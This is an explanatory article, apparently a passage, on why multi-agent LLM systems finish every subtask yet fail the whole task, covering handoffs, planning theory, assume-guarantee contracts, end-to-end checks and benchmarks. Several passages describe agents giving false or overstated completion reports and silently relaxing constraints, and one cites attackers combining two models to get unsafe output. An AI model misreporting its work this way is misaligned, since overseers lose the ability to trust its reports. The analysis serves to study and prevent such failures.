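# When AI agents finish their subtasks but not the task

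## How agent systems divide a task and where completion can go wrong

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking actions. The model reads the goal as text and chooses an action, such as searching the web, running a command or editing a file. Surrounding software performs the action, which developers call a tool call, and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. The record of messages, tool calls and tool results from a run is its *trace*.

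A single agent can carry a whole job this way, but everything it reads accumulates in its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. OpenAI warns in *Subagents*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, that a conversation full of test logs and exploration notes can become less reliable over time. In Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria give the example of an agent that deals with 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declares the job done. They add that a long-running agent repeatedly condenses its own history to save room, and can lose a prohibition from the original request in the process.

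Developers often divide a task among agents. An *orchestrator*, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, splits the user's request into *subtasks*, gives each one to a *worker* and combines the results. Many products call workers subagents. The *parent goal* is the user's original request, including every condition on the result as a whole. A *handoff* is any point where one agent passes instructions, results or a report to another.

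Splitting a task reduces the load on each context window, but it also makes it possible to finish every subtask without meeting the overall goal. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that besides dividing the task, someone must take responsibility for the outcome, monitor progress and make sure the distributed work respects the original constraints. They say current systems tend to neglect all of this.

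### One request, from division to delivery

In this invented example, a user asks an agent system to book a trip to a Friday concert in another city. The whole trip may cost at most $1,000. The traveller must drop a suitcase at the hotel and reach the concert hall by 6:30 pm, when the doors close. The budget and the schedule are *global constraints*, meaning requirements on the combined result.

The orchestrator starts with the full request in its context. It writes three instructions, each with a *local criterion*, a condition it can check on one subtask without looking at the others. The workers then make their bookings.

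| Worker | Instruction | Booking |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Return fare of $500 or less, landing by 5:00 pm | $480, landing at 4:50 pm |
| Hotel | $400 or less, within 60 minutes of the airport | $370, 60 minutes from the airport |
| Event | Seat at Friday's concert for $200 or less | $190, doors close at 6:30 pm |

An orchestrator passes very little information to a worker when it assigns a subtask. Anthropic explains in *Subagents in the SDK* that a worker in its coding agent, Claude Code, normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation, although a special type of worker called a fork copies it. A normal worker has its own standing instructions and usually the project's instruction file, but the orchestrator can pass it only a text prompt, so that prompt has to include any decision the worker needs. Moonshot AI describes the same isolation for its own coding agent, Kimi Code, in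 *Agents and Sub-Agents*. In the trip example, the hotel worker has no information about the concert unless the orchestrator includes it in the prompt.

The hotel worker might now make dozens of tool calls to compare rooms, read cancellation terms and fill in a payment form. The orchestrator receives none of this, only a *completion report* at the end, which is the worker's own statement of what it did and whether it finished. In this case, the worker reports one room for $370, an hour from the airport. Kimi Code's built-in workers are instructed that "your final message is the entire handoff".

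The worker's trace still exists. Moonshot AI's Kimi Code saves each worker's messages to a file on disk, and OpenAI's desktop app lets users open each worker's thread. An orchestrator on a programming task can also open the files that a worker changed, or run the tests itself. By default it gets only the short report, and inspecting further takes time and context, which delegation was supposed to save. How much inspection a report needs depends on the subtask. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, with open-ended research, where the delegator needs either a highly trusted worker or resource-intensive oversight. In travel booking, a hotel's confirmation number is easier to check than a flight worker's claim that no cheaper fare exists.

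The orchestrator then merges the three confirmations into one itinerary. Each confirmation satisfies its local criterion, but the bookings together cost $480 + $370 + $190 = $1,040, which is $40 too much. The traveller lands at 4:50 pm and reaches the hotel at 5:50 pm at the earliest. The hotel is 50 minutes from the concert hall, so the traveller gets there at 6:40 pm, after the doors have closed.

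Nobody misreported anything. The three spending limits add up to $1,100, so the workers could all obey them and still overspend, and no instruction limited the distance between hotel and hall. The division was therefore not a *sufficient decomposition*, a set of subtasks whose joint success guarantees the parent goal (theorists have worked out conditions for this). The orchestrator could have caught the overspend more easily than the late arrival. It could have found the overspend by adding up the costs in the completion reports, but no report contained the 50-minute journey, so it would have had to look that up.

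A *handoff check* tests one worker's result before another agent uses it. It would have passed all three bookings if it applied only their local criteria. An *end-to-end check* tests the merged result against the parent goal and could have caught both errors, but a check run after payment would have found the problem too late to fix it. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for actions that nobody can undo, and buying a non-refundable fare is a small example.

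When the work is delivered, the user reads the orchestrator's account of the trip. Anthropic notes that an orchestrator may summarize a worker's report in its own response, so the user can get a summary of a summary.

### Four failures behind a finished checklist

Small changes to the trip produce different failures, and they call for different remedies.

Suppose the hotel's payment page returned an error and the worker still wrote "booked". The completion report is false, and it is an *overclaim* if the worker's trace shows that it did not do the work it reported. Adding up prices and travel times will not expose an overclaim, since the numbers may still fit. Someone has to compare the report with the trace or ask the hotel.

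Orchestrators can make unsupported claims too. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on programming tasks and read the traces of runs that used workers. In one run, four Kimi Code workers built separate modules for a port of a software library called bidict. The orchestrator declared the task complete after comparing the merged program's normal output and exit codes with the original's. It ignored the error messages, although it had already noted that the port simplified them.

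The orchestrator can also fail to assign a requirement to any worker. If the user had asked for step-free access throughout and the orchestrator had left this out of all three prompts, every report would be true but the trip would still be unusable for this traveller. Li and colleagues describe a Kimi Code run that was meant to rebuild a Python package called verifiers. The orchestrator divided the parsers and rubrics, the utilities and scripts, the documentation, the example environments and a mock client among five workers, but assigned the core module to none of them. One worker reported that the missing classes made end-to-end testing impossible, but the submitted package passed none of the official tests. Such omissions don't always cause failure. In another run, the orchestrator didn't tell a worker about a required export list, and the finished package still passed every test.

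The original trip is an *integration failure*, in which correct parts do not fit together. The same problem occurs in software at the interfaces between components. When Kimi Code rebuilt a file-handling library, one worker wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while the worker writing the tests expected text such as "755". Other tests assumed different function signatures. Li and colleagues report nine failures in the first joint test run, which the orchestrator then had to reconcile. Each worker had followed its instructions, but the instructions did not fully specify the interface.

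Missing requirements and integration failures can overlap. In the trip example, one could say that a requirement was also missing, because nobody was responsible for the total budget. A workable way to tell them apart is by the repair needed. A missing requirement calls for work that no subtask included, while an integration failure calls for changing or replacing a part that had already passed its own check.

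Finally, the assembly can go wrong even when the parts are correct and compatible. The orchestrator could leave the concert ticket out of the itinerary. Or it could check that the trip fits together, and then the flight worker, still running, could find a cheaper seat and move the traveller to a plane that lands at 7:00 pm. The check was correct when it was made, but it applied to a booking that no longer exists. Li and colleagues describe something similar in a Codex run. The orchestrator had written and built a port of a geometry library, and a worker then replaced the main file and the build settings in the shared folder with a different layout. The orchestrator noticed and reconciled the two versions, which took unplanned work, and the result passed its official test.

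All four failures differ from cases in which a worker openly reports that it failed. If the hotel worker reports that no room within an hour of the airport costs $400 or less, the user may still not get the trip, but the orchestrator has accurate information and can raise the limit, assign the search again or go back to the user. Coding products label such cases explicitly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code marks a worker's output as partial when the worker reaches its turn limit. OpenAI's setup guide, also titled *Subagents*, describes batch jobs in which Codex assigns one worker to each row of a spreadsheet and records an error in the row of any worker that exits without reporting.

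A visible failure helps only if the orchestrator acts on it. In a Claude Code run in the study by Li and colleagues, a rate limit interrupted a worker that was looking for inputs that would break the program. The orchestrator neither restarted the worker nor took over the search, and the final program failed one of its 148 official tests.

### How three coding products hand out work

Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code all use an orchestrator and workers, but they differ in when the workers return results and in what the orchestrator can do while it waits. These differences affect where an unfinished or incompatible piece can go unnoticed.

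In Codex, workers' results reach the orchestrator one by one. Li and colleagues inspected the code and found that the orchestrator launches a worker with a single assignment and immediately regains control. It can do part of the programming itself, exchange messages with workers, and resume its own work as each result arrives. OpenAI's statement that Codex waits for all requested results before giving a consolidated response refers to the answer to the user. Early results leave time for checking and repair, but the orchestrator and its workers may be editing the same files at the same time. OpenAI advises more caution with parallel work that writes code than with parallel reading. Codex also delegates less freely than the other two. Users normally have to ask for workers, directly or through a project's instruction files, although OpenAI now lets ChatGPT delegate on its own initiative at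 the highest setting, Ultra.

Claude Code can also start individual workers, but for large jobs it has a feature called dynamic workflows. As Anthropic explains in *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude writes a short program that sets out the stages of the job, which separate software then runs. By default, up to 16 workers run at once, with a limit of 1,000 per run. The results of each stage stay in the program's variables, and only the final answer enters Claude's context. Commonly, the program starts many workers and then merges their results in a step that waits for all of them to finish.

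Under this design, the program determines what information reaches the orchestrator. When a worker in a parallel stage stops on an unrecoverable error, the program receives an empty value instead of a result. Anthropic's sample program, which audits a set of files for missing security checks, deletes these empty values before returning its list. If 3 of 50 audits failed, a program like this would return 47 results without mentioning the other three. The user could find the failed workers in a separate progress view, but not in the final answer.

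Kimi Code's feature for large jobs is AgentSwarm. According to Moonshot AI's *Built-in Tools*, it launches up to 128 workers from one shared template, waits for all of them to finish, and gives the orchestrator a single combined report. If a worker exceeds its time limit, which is two hours by default, Kimi Code aborts it and lists it as failed.

Li and colleagues trace a run that shows the weakness of waiting for every worker to finish. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequence data. The orchestrator wrote the shared code and, after 17.5 minutes, divided 22 commands among 20 workers. It then waited for the whole batch, assuming each worker had two hours. Two workers reported completion by minute 27, but the orchestrator took no further action, and the other 18 were still running when time ran out. Five of those had already written their source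 files, but the worker responsible for the central `seq` command had written nothing. The program compiled and passed 92 of 440 tests. The division of work was reasonable, but the orchestrator had no point before the deadline at which it could inspect the pieces, fill the gaps and test the whole program.

### What different kinds of study can show

Single cases like these establish that a failure happens, but researchers need other evidence to show how often it happens and what prevents it. Formal work can prove when finished subtasks guarantee the parent goal, though only for tasks that meet its assumptions. Benchmarks that score the parts and the whole separately measure how far the two scores differ. An experiment that tests each part alone and then merges them can also distinguish incompatibility from bad work, because an incompatible part passes alone but fails after the merge. To study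 false reports, researchers need to compare an agent's claims with its trace, or give a false claim to a second agent and observe what it does next.

Researchers can show in detail what goes wrong by sorting failed traces into categories. However, they cannot get a failure rate for ordinary use from failed runs alone, and a fault that appears in a trace did not necessarily cause the bad result. Running the same agent with and without workers measures the net effect of delegation, but does not by itself show which mechanism is responsible. In the three coding products, that effect included using 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens with workers as without. Trials that add a check at a handoff, or a reviewer after the merge, test a remedy directly, but only against the errors that occur in the trial. Evidence from deployed agents is closest to everyday use, though it seldom includes a run of the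 same request under another design for comparison.

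## What theory says about when finished subtasks add up to a finished task

Write G for the parent goal and g₁, …, gₙ for the success conditions of the subtasks. A finished checklist guarantees a finished task when three clauses hold:

1. Implication: g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ⇒ G. If all the conditions are true together, the parent goal is true.
2. Truth: every gᵢ is true, and not merely reported as true.
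3. Persistence: every gᵢ still holds in the result that the user receives.

The implication clause restates the definition of a sufficient decomposition. It may depend on fixed facts about the world, such as the distance from an airport to a concert hall, but not on lucky choices by the workers. Each of the four failures in the trip example violates one clause.

| Failure | Clause it breaks | In the trip |
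|---|---|---|
| False completion report | Truth | The worker writes "booked" after a payment error |
| Missing requirement | Implication | No prompt mentions step-free access |
| Integration failure | Implication | Three bookings within their limits cost $1,040 |
| Faulty assembly | Persistence | The flight changes after the final check |

Missing requirements and integration failures break the same clause but need different fixes. If step-free access is missing, the orchestrator can add it to each worker's instructions. The $1,000 budget covers all three bookings, so no worker can check it alone. The orchestrator could replace it with a limit for each booking, say $480 for the flight, $330 for the hotel and $190 for the concert, which add up to $1,000. A trip that meets these limits stays within budget, but the limits also rule out acceptable trips, such as one with a $500 flight and a $300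 hotel.

A system can break a clause and still succeed, as in the run with the omitted export list. What it loses is the guarantee.

### Subgoals that undo one another

Researchers in classical planning encountered the persistence problem in the 1970s. Their programs search for a sequence of actions that turns a known starting state into a goal state. The obvious way to reach several goals is to plan for each one and run the plans in turn. *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver* (Tate, 1975) uses the term "interaction problems" for cases where this can fail. One example is swapping the values of two registers. If x holds 1 and y holds 2, copying y into x achieves half of the swap but erases the 1 that y was supposed to receive.

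The best-known case is the Sussman anomaly. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) describes it with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block may move at a time, and only when nothing is on top of it.

Give the subgoal "A on B" to one worker and "B on C" to another. If the first worker starts, it moves C to the table, puts A on B and truthfully reports success. The second worker now needs to move B, but A is on top of it, and taking A off destroys the finished subgoal. If the second worker starts instead, it puts B on C at once. But C is still sitting on A, so the first worker has to dismantle the tower to reach A. The plan that works interleaves the two jobs:

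1. Move C to the table.
2. Put B on C.
3. Put A on B.

Moves 1 and 3 belong to the subgoal "A on B", and move 2 belongs to "B on C". The parent goal is the conjunction of the two subgoals, so the implication clause holds trivially. Only the order of work causes the trouble, and a handoff check made right after either subtask would pass.

The puzzle is named after Gerald Sussman, who described HACKER in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). HACKER solved problems from a library of procedures and wrote a new procedure when none applied. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed leaving the order of actions partly open during planning, so that the program does not commit too early to finishing one subgoal before another. Chapman turned this idea into a simple algorithm called TWEAK and proved that any plan it returns achieves all the goals together, and that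 it finds such a plan whenever one exists.

The proof depends on TWEAK describing each action by the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts the action makes true or false. An action changes nothing else, so the program can work out whether a later step would undo an earlier result, and reorder the steps if it would. Chapman concedes that this representation is too restrictive for most domains, and offers theorems suggesting that no efficient general planner could handle much richer representations.

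Language-model agents work outside these restrictions. A command that installs a software package may change files that no instruction mentions, and another worker may be editing the same folder. Agents also misjudge their starting state, which classical planners of this kind take as given. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, borrowed the idea of a subtask graph from planning research to study 142 failed runs on five benchmarks. They marked the first subtask that went wrong in each run. Depending on the model, 27% to 30% of the failures began with an agent that had not gathered the information it needed, a category that includes agents that were mistaken about where they were in the environment. Other agents broke a rule of the domain or wrongly blocked an action that the rules allowed. A proof like Chapman's does not cover an agent that makes any of these mistakes. The study used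 single agents and models from 2025, so its percentages do not describe current orchestrators.

### Plans that nobody can fill in

An orchestrator usually divides a task before anyone knows the details. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, studied planners that work the same way. Such a planner first solves a simplified version of the problem, for instance one that ignores some preconditions of actions, and then fills the gaps between the steps of this abstract plan with concrete actions. A hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever the problem has a concrete solution, every abstract solution can be refined into one. The planner then never has to go back and change the abstract plan.

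Bacchus and Yang say that practical hierarchies often lack this property, so they model the case where an abstract solution is refinable only with probability p. The property holds when p = 1. When p is lower, the planner may fill in several levels of detail before it reaches a dead end and has to try another abstract plan. In their experiments, abstraction made search more efficient only in hierarchies where most abstract solutions were refinable. In other hierarchies, it sometimes made the planner slower than it was with no hierarchy.

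They also calculate how much work it takes to fill gaps that depend on one another. If the planner has b options at each step and a gap needs k steps, filling it takes on the order of bᵏ operations. If r gaps interact, the planner must solve them together, which takes on the order of bʳᵏ operations. With b = 3 and k = 4, three independent gaps take about 3 × 81 = 243 operations, while three interacting gaps take about 3¹² = 531,441. Much of the benefit of dividing a task therefore comes from dividing it where the parts barely affect each other.

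In the trip example, "book a flight, a hotel and a seat" is the abstract plan. If the cheapest flight costs $480 and the cheapest seat $190, at most $330 is left for the hotel, and there may be no room near the hall at that price. Taking a train instead of flying might still make the trip possible, but only if the orchestrator reconsiders how it divided the job. An orchestrator that divides the job once, waits and merges the results assumes downward refinement without having established that it holds.

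Bacchus and Yang give a test that can establish the property in certain hierarchies, but it needs a formal list of each action's preconditions, which a plan in ordinary prose lacks. Classical planners also recognise a dead end when no sequence of actions satisfies the remaining conditions. A language-model worker in the same position may instead relax a condition without reporting it and return a room for $370, and then nothing prompts the orchestrator to go back.

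### Contracts between the parts

Engineers who divide a car or an aircraft among suppliers face a similar problem and have developed a theory for it. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, describes an *assume-guarantee contract* as a specification of what a component expects from its environment and what it must provide. The practical aim is to let a company subcontract parts of a system while guaranteeing that they will integrate correctly (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014, *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*). An earlier model by Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) allows one component to have several contracts, covering both what it does and non-functional matters such as timing.

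Let the whole system guarantee G when its own assumption A holds, and let subtask i guarantee Gᵢ when its assumption Aᵢ holds. The designer then has to prove two things:

- A and all the guarantees G₁, …, Gₙ together imply G.
- For each subtask i, A and the guarantees of the other subtasks imply Aᵢ.

The guarantees serve as the conditions gᵢ, and the additional proof ensures that the assumptions given to each worker hold. When two components each depend on the other's guarantee, the designer also needs to show that the reasoning is not circular, for example by establishing which component has to act first.

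A contract for the hotel worker might say that it must find a room for at most $330, within 60 minutes of the airport and 30 minutes of the hall, assuming that the flight lands by 5:00 pm and the hall closes its doors at 6:30. The flight worker guarantees the landing time, and the user's request supplies the closing time. The journey now fits even in the worst case, since 5:00 pm plus 90 minutes is 6:30. Limits of $480 and $190 on the other two bookings keep the total within budget. If the hotel worker fails to find a room, the failure appears in its own subtask, where a handoff check can detect it. A contract that fixed the function's return type would likewise have prevented the file-permission mismatch in the Kimi Code run. Tomašev and colleagues propose a related practice for AI agents, which they call contract-first decomposition.

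The mathematics guarantees integration only if every component fulfils its contract whenever the contract's assumptions hold. An engineer may be able to prove this for a small controller with a known program, but nobody can currently prove it for a large language model that interprets a contract written in prose and chooses its own actions. Contracts also cover only the interactions that somebody thought to write down.

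### Whether tests of separate agents still count after assembly

Engineers commonly test components first and then limit system tests to the interactions between them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that this approach fails for teams of AI agents. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified two conditions that the approach depends on. A component's behaviour in tests must reliably predict its behaviour in the system, and the system's behaviour must follow from the components and their specified interactions.

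In conventional engineering, designers specify the interface between two components in advance and testers can test against it, whereas the interface between two agents is output that one generates during the run and the other interprets. A worker inside the system therefore receives inputs that its testers never supplied, which undermines the first condition. The second condition fails because nobody has specified the interactions, which take shape only as the system runs. In one of the paper's scenarios, separate subagents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is valid, but the plans may assume different timelines or different positions for the same forces, and tests of the individual subagents cannot reveal the conflict.

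Richard and colleagues infer this from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods, and acknowledge that they have not demonstrated it in operational tests. One experiment they cite, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), comes close. Attackers obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This shows that a property of the parts does not always carry over to the whole. But the models were combined to cause harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often cooperating workers produce incompatible results.

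The contract approach addresses part of the argument. Richard and colleagues' second condition fails because the interactions are unspecified, and a contract would specify them. In the military scenario, the orchestrator could give all three subagents the same force positions and timetable, and reject any plan that departs from them. That would remove this conflict, but it would not help with a dependency nobody noticed, or with a plan that uses the agreed format and timetable but contains a wrong estimate. Richard and colleagues make the latter point about validation at each handoff, which can identify malformed or out-of-range content but not content that is "structurally correct yet substantively incorrect".

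Certifying an agent also differs from checking its work. Richard and colleagues ask whether tests done today justify trusting a system in future missions, which depends on how its agents will behave on inputs nobody has seen. A user with one finished itinerary has three bookings whose prices and times are fixed, so a program can verify the guarantees on them without predicting what the workers would do next time. The composability argument is therefore much stronger against advance certification than against checking contracts on each finished result. How much such checks help depends on the task, because a price or a data type is far easier to check than the soundness of a research summary.

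### Checking at the ends

Since contracts can omit something, a system also needs a check on the whole. The classic argument for one is in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), which considers a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may misread the file, software may garble it while copying, memory may fail briefly, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these dangers. So the program should finish by reading the stored copy back from B's disk, computing its checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and comparing that with the original's, then trying again if they differ. Since the program needs this final check however reliable the network is, extra reliability inside the network affects only how often it has to retry.

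"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" illustrates the danger with an incident at M.I.T. A network there checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the computers that connect local networks, and programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But the data was unprotected while stored inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. The hop-by-hop checks did not catch the swaps, which corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. An orchestrator that accepts a correct report and then misstates it in a summary similarly introduces an error after one check, where the next check cannot catch it.

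Saltzer and colleagues say their design guideline is "not an absolute rule", and they see a use for early checks. If a network drops one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete on the first attempt only 37% of the time, so repairing losses along the way makes sense. They justify these checks as a way to improve performance and rely on the final check to ensure a correct result.

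Their file transfer has advantages that agent tasks often lack. The program can compare the copy with the original exactly and with little work, and copying again does no harm. A trip that has yet to be planned has no original to check against, and a second attempt at booking may cost money. Saltzer and colleagues point to the *two-phase commit* for actions that should happen only if other actions also succeed. Each participant first prepares, and none makes its action final until all are ready. A travel system could hold the flight, the room and the seat, check the whole itinerary, and only then pay.

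Saltzer and colleagues also point out that a network can confirm that it delivered a message, but the sender needs confirmation that the receiving program acted on it, which only that program can give. An agent's completion report is this second kind of confirmation, but it is less dependable than an ordinary program's because a language model can report work it hasn't done. An end-to-end check for agents therefore has to examine the result and compare it with the user's request, rather than with the orchestrator's restatement of that request.

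### A calculation with ten subtasks

A simple model shows how much the two kinds of check can contribute. Each of ten subtasks succeeds with probability 0.95, and each of the 45 pairs is compatible with probability 0.99. The model assumes that these events are independent, that checks never reject good work, and that repairs cause no new faults.

A task can be likely to fail even when each of its parts looks reliable. Suppose a task has ten subtasks that each succeed with probability 0.95, and each of the 45 pairs of subtasks is compatible with probability 0.99. If these events are all independent, all ten subtasks succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and all 45 pairs are compatible with probability 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.64. The whole task needs both, so it succeeds with probability of about 0.38.

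A handoff check that catches and repairs 80% of failed subtasks raises the probability that each subtask is correct to 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.99. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰ × 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.58. Even a perfect handoff check could not raise this above 0.64, because it checks subtasks one at a time and leaves every incompatible pair in place. An end-to-end check can catch both failed subtasks and incompatible pairs, and the table assumes that it also finds and repairs 80% of them.

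| Checks | All subtasks correct | All pairs compatible | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Handoff, 80% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Handoff, perfect | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| End-to-end, 80% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Both, 80% each | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Assuming the same 80% rate for both kinds of check favours the end-to-end check, since a fault is often harder to locate and repair after the merge. But a final check is useful even when it repairs nothing. With the 80% handoff checks in place, 42% of merged results are still bad. If a final check catches and withholds four-fifths of those, about 87% of the results that reach users are good, compared with 58% without the final check.

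The limit of 0.64 depends on how many pairs of subtasks can clash. If the ten subtasks form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, 9 pairs can clash instead of 45, and the limit rises to 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91. If twenty subtasks all interact, 190 pairs can clash, and the limit falls to 0.15.

Real errors are not independent. If one worker uses the wrong units, its output may be incompatible with all nine others, so incompatibilities tend to cluster in fewer runs. The same applies if all the workers misread a shared term. If individual failure rates stay the same, this clustering makes a run more likely to have no defects. The calculation can help compare checks but should not be treated as a forecast.

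Correlation between a worker and its checker does more damage. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason. Suppose that half of all defects come from misunderstandings that the checkers share and never catch, and that the checkers catch 80% of the rest. Handoff checks then raise the success rate from 0.38 to only 0.47. An end-to-end check alone raises it to 0.56, compared with 0.83 if the checker were independent. Using both raises it to 0.59, compared with 0.90 for independent checkers. Adding more checks with the same blind spots would still leave the rate below 0.62. To go higher, the system needs a check that does not depend on the shared misunderstanding, such as adding up the actual prices or asking the hotel whether the booking exists.

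## Benchmarks that score the parts and the whole separately

Most agent benchmarks record one result per run, success or failure. A few also record how many parts of the task the agent got right. With both scores, researchers can tell an agent that did little of the work from one that did nearly all of it and still failed. In the trip example, a system that never books the hotel completes two of the three subtasks, while the system that overspends by $40 completes all three. A benchmark with only a final score gives both zero.

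Some gap between the two scores is unavoidable. In the calculation with ten subtasks, a 5% error rate in each subtask caused 40% of runs to fail, even with no conflicts between the parts. To show that the parts failed to work together, researchers need runs that passed every subtask check but still failed the whole task.

### Travel plans that meet most of their constraints

TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark with 1,225 trip requests, made the gap between completing parts of a task and completing the whole well known. Plans must meet commonsense constraints, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice, and hard constraints, such as staying within the user's budget. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules. The micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints satisfied, pooled over all plans. The macro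 pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every applicable constraint of one type. A plan passes overall only if it satisfies all constraints of both types and has the required format.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that GPT-4 had an overall pass rate of 0.6% when the benchmark appeared. It concludes that competence at sub-skills does not reliably add up to success on the whole task, and connects this to the "compositionality gap", an earlier finding that models answer sub-questions correctly more often than the larger question built from them. The synthesis is narrative and draws partly on models from 2023 and 2024, so it shows that the pattern recurs across benchmarks but is a poor measure of its present size.

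Later TravelPlanner results vary widely. *CARL* (2026), which trains models to respect constraints, includes a baseline score for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes a hierarchy of planning agents, and the table gives the test result for the larger of its two models. *TriFlow* (2025) also uses GPT-4o, but divides the work into retrieval, planning and up to eight rounds of refinement.

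| System | Commonsense constraints met | Plans meeting all of them | Plans passing overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in *CARL* | 84.7% | 31.1% | 7.8% |
| *HiMAP-Travel* | 94.6% | 67.0% | 52.7% |
| *TriFlow* | not given | 95.0% | 91.1% |

TravelPlanner has eight categories of commonsense constraint. If errors were independent and equally common in each category, GPT-4o would meet all eight in 0.847⁸ ≈ 26% of plans and HiMAP-Travel in 0.946⁸ ≈ 64%. The observed figures are 31% and 67%, so ordinary errors spread over eight requirements are enough to produce the gap between the per-constraint and whole-plan pass rates. Most of that gap disappeared in TriFlow, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to the refinement stage alone. A program can check TravelPlanner's constraints, which makes a faulty plan easier to repair than a weak research summary.

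Scores for the parts and the whole can move in opposite directions. Nimasha and colleagues added a loop that revised GPT-4o's plans solely to bring them within budget. The share of commonsense constraints met fell from 88.9% to 81.1%, but the share of plans passing overall rose from 25% to 35%. The share of plans meeting every commonsense constraint stayed at 35%, so the revisions seem to have added errors mostly to plans that already had some.

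### SkillHorizon: 5,250 runs with both scores

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of paired scores. It has seven simulated business environments, covering finance, field maintenance, social media campaigns, logistics, research, documentation and manufacturing. A generator links business activities into longer tasks, in which later activities need earlier outputs, compete for shared resources or require revision when the data changes. A rule-based program first completes every task, which proves that it is possible. A task's workload is the number of tokens in that program's tool calls and their results. There are 210 tasks in each of five workload bands, from 64K to 1M tokens.

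Five models attempted all 1,050 tasks. Each run used a single agent, so the study covers long tasks with dependent stages but not handoffs between agents.

If a task has G local goals and the agent has met g of them when it stops, its local completion is g/G. Task success requires meeting all G goals and some further conditions on the whole task. In logistics, for example, each passenger booking is a local goal, and the complete task also requires delivering cargo and freight.

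Average local completion fell from 90.4% in the smallest workload band to 46.8% in the largest, and the share of tasks completed in full fell from 75.5% to 22.3%. The gap between the two scores was widest in finance, where GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of local goals at the largest workload but completed none of the 30 tasks in full.

Liu and colleagues then calculated how often runs succeeded once they had reached a given level of local completion.

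| Workload | Success with at least 80% of local goals met | With at least 90% | With 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 92.1% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| 128K | 85.8% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| 256K | 80.2% | 87.3% | 100.0% |
| 512K | 75.9% | 83.1% | 100.0% |
| 1M | 65.7% | 71.6% | 96.3% |

One would expect success in the 80% and 90% columns to fall as tasks grow, even if every finished part fitted perfectly, because the same percentage leaves more work unfinished in a larger task. A run that meets 90% of its goals can have at most two work packages missing in the smallest finance task, which has 24, but up to 115 in the largest, which has 1,152. The decline is therefore not by itself evidence that finished parts combine less well in larger tasks.

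The decline almost disappears in the 100% column, which removes this confound. Only 11 runs met every local goal but failed the overall task, two in finance at the smallest workload and nine in field maintenance at the largest. The published percentages imply that 356 runs at the largest workload met at least 80% of their local goals, and that 122 of them failed the overall task. Of those 122, 113 had at least one unmet local goal.

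Many of SkillHorizon's local goals already include integration, so its results don't show that integration hardly ever fails. A finance work package counts as complete only when its results are current and the accounts for its stage include them. A social media campaign needs valid source evidence and a permitted audience. These criteria are not strictly local, because checking them requires looking at other parts of the task. An output that is sound by itself but unusable in the next stage therefore counts as an unmet local goal.

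In SocialOps, the social media environment, agents can run supplied scripts to calculate values that a later operation needs, such as the current load on an audience, and then submit those values. Liu and colleagues found 24,713 submissions that matched the output of an earlier successful script, yet the environment still rejected 3,387 of them (13.7%). Averaged over runs, the rejection rate rose from 3.4% at the smallest workload to 16.5% at the largest. Most rejections concerned required historical sources or current audience loads.

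A script works on whatever inputs the agent selects, so it can run without error on the wrong source or on a figure that later goes out of date. These cases are more accurately described as "correct computation" than "correct result". Agents could often recover by trying again after a rejection, and three of the five models still completed more than half of the SocialOps tasks at the largest workload. The problem was rare in manufacturing, where the environment rejected only one of 1,495 comparable submissions.

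Agents were also less likely to pass a step on the first attempt if it relied on an earlier result that the software had dropped from the context when condensing the history. They passed 77.2% of the time in these cases, compared with 84.5% when the result was still in the context. After retries, the pass rates were 89.8% and 91.8%. The comparison uses steps from the same runs, but the steps may have differed in difficulty.

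### Search agents that stop with conditions unchecked

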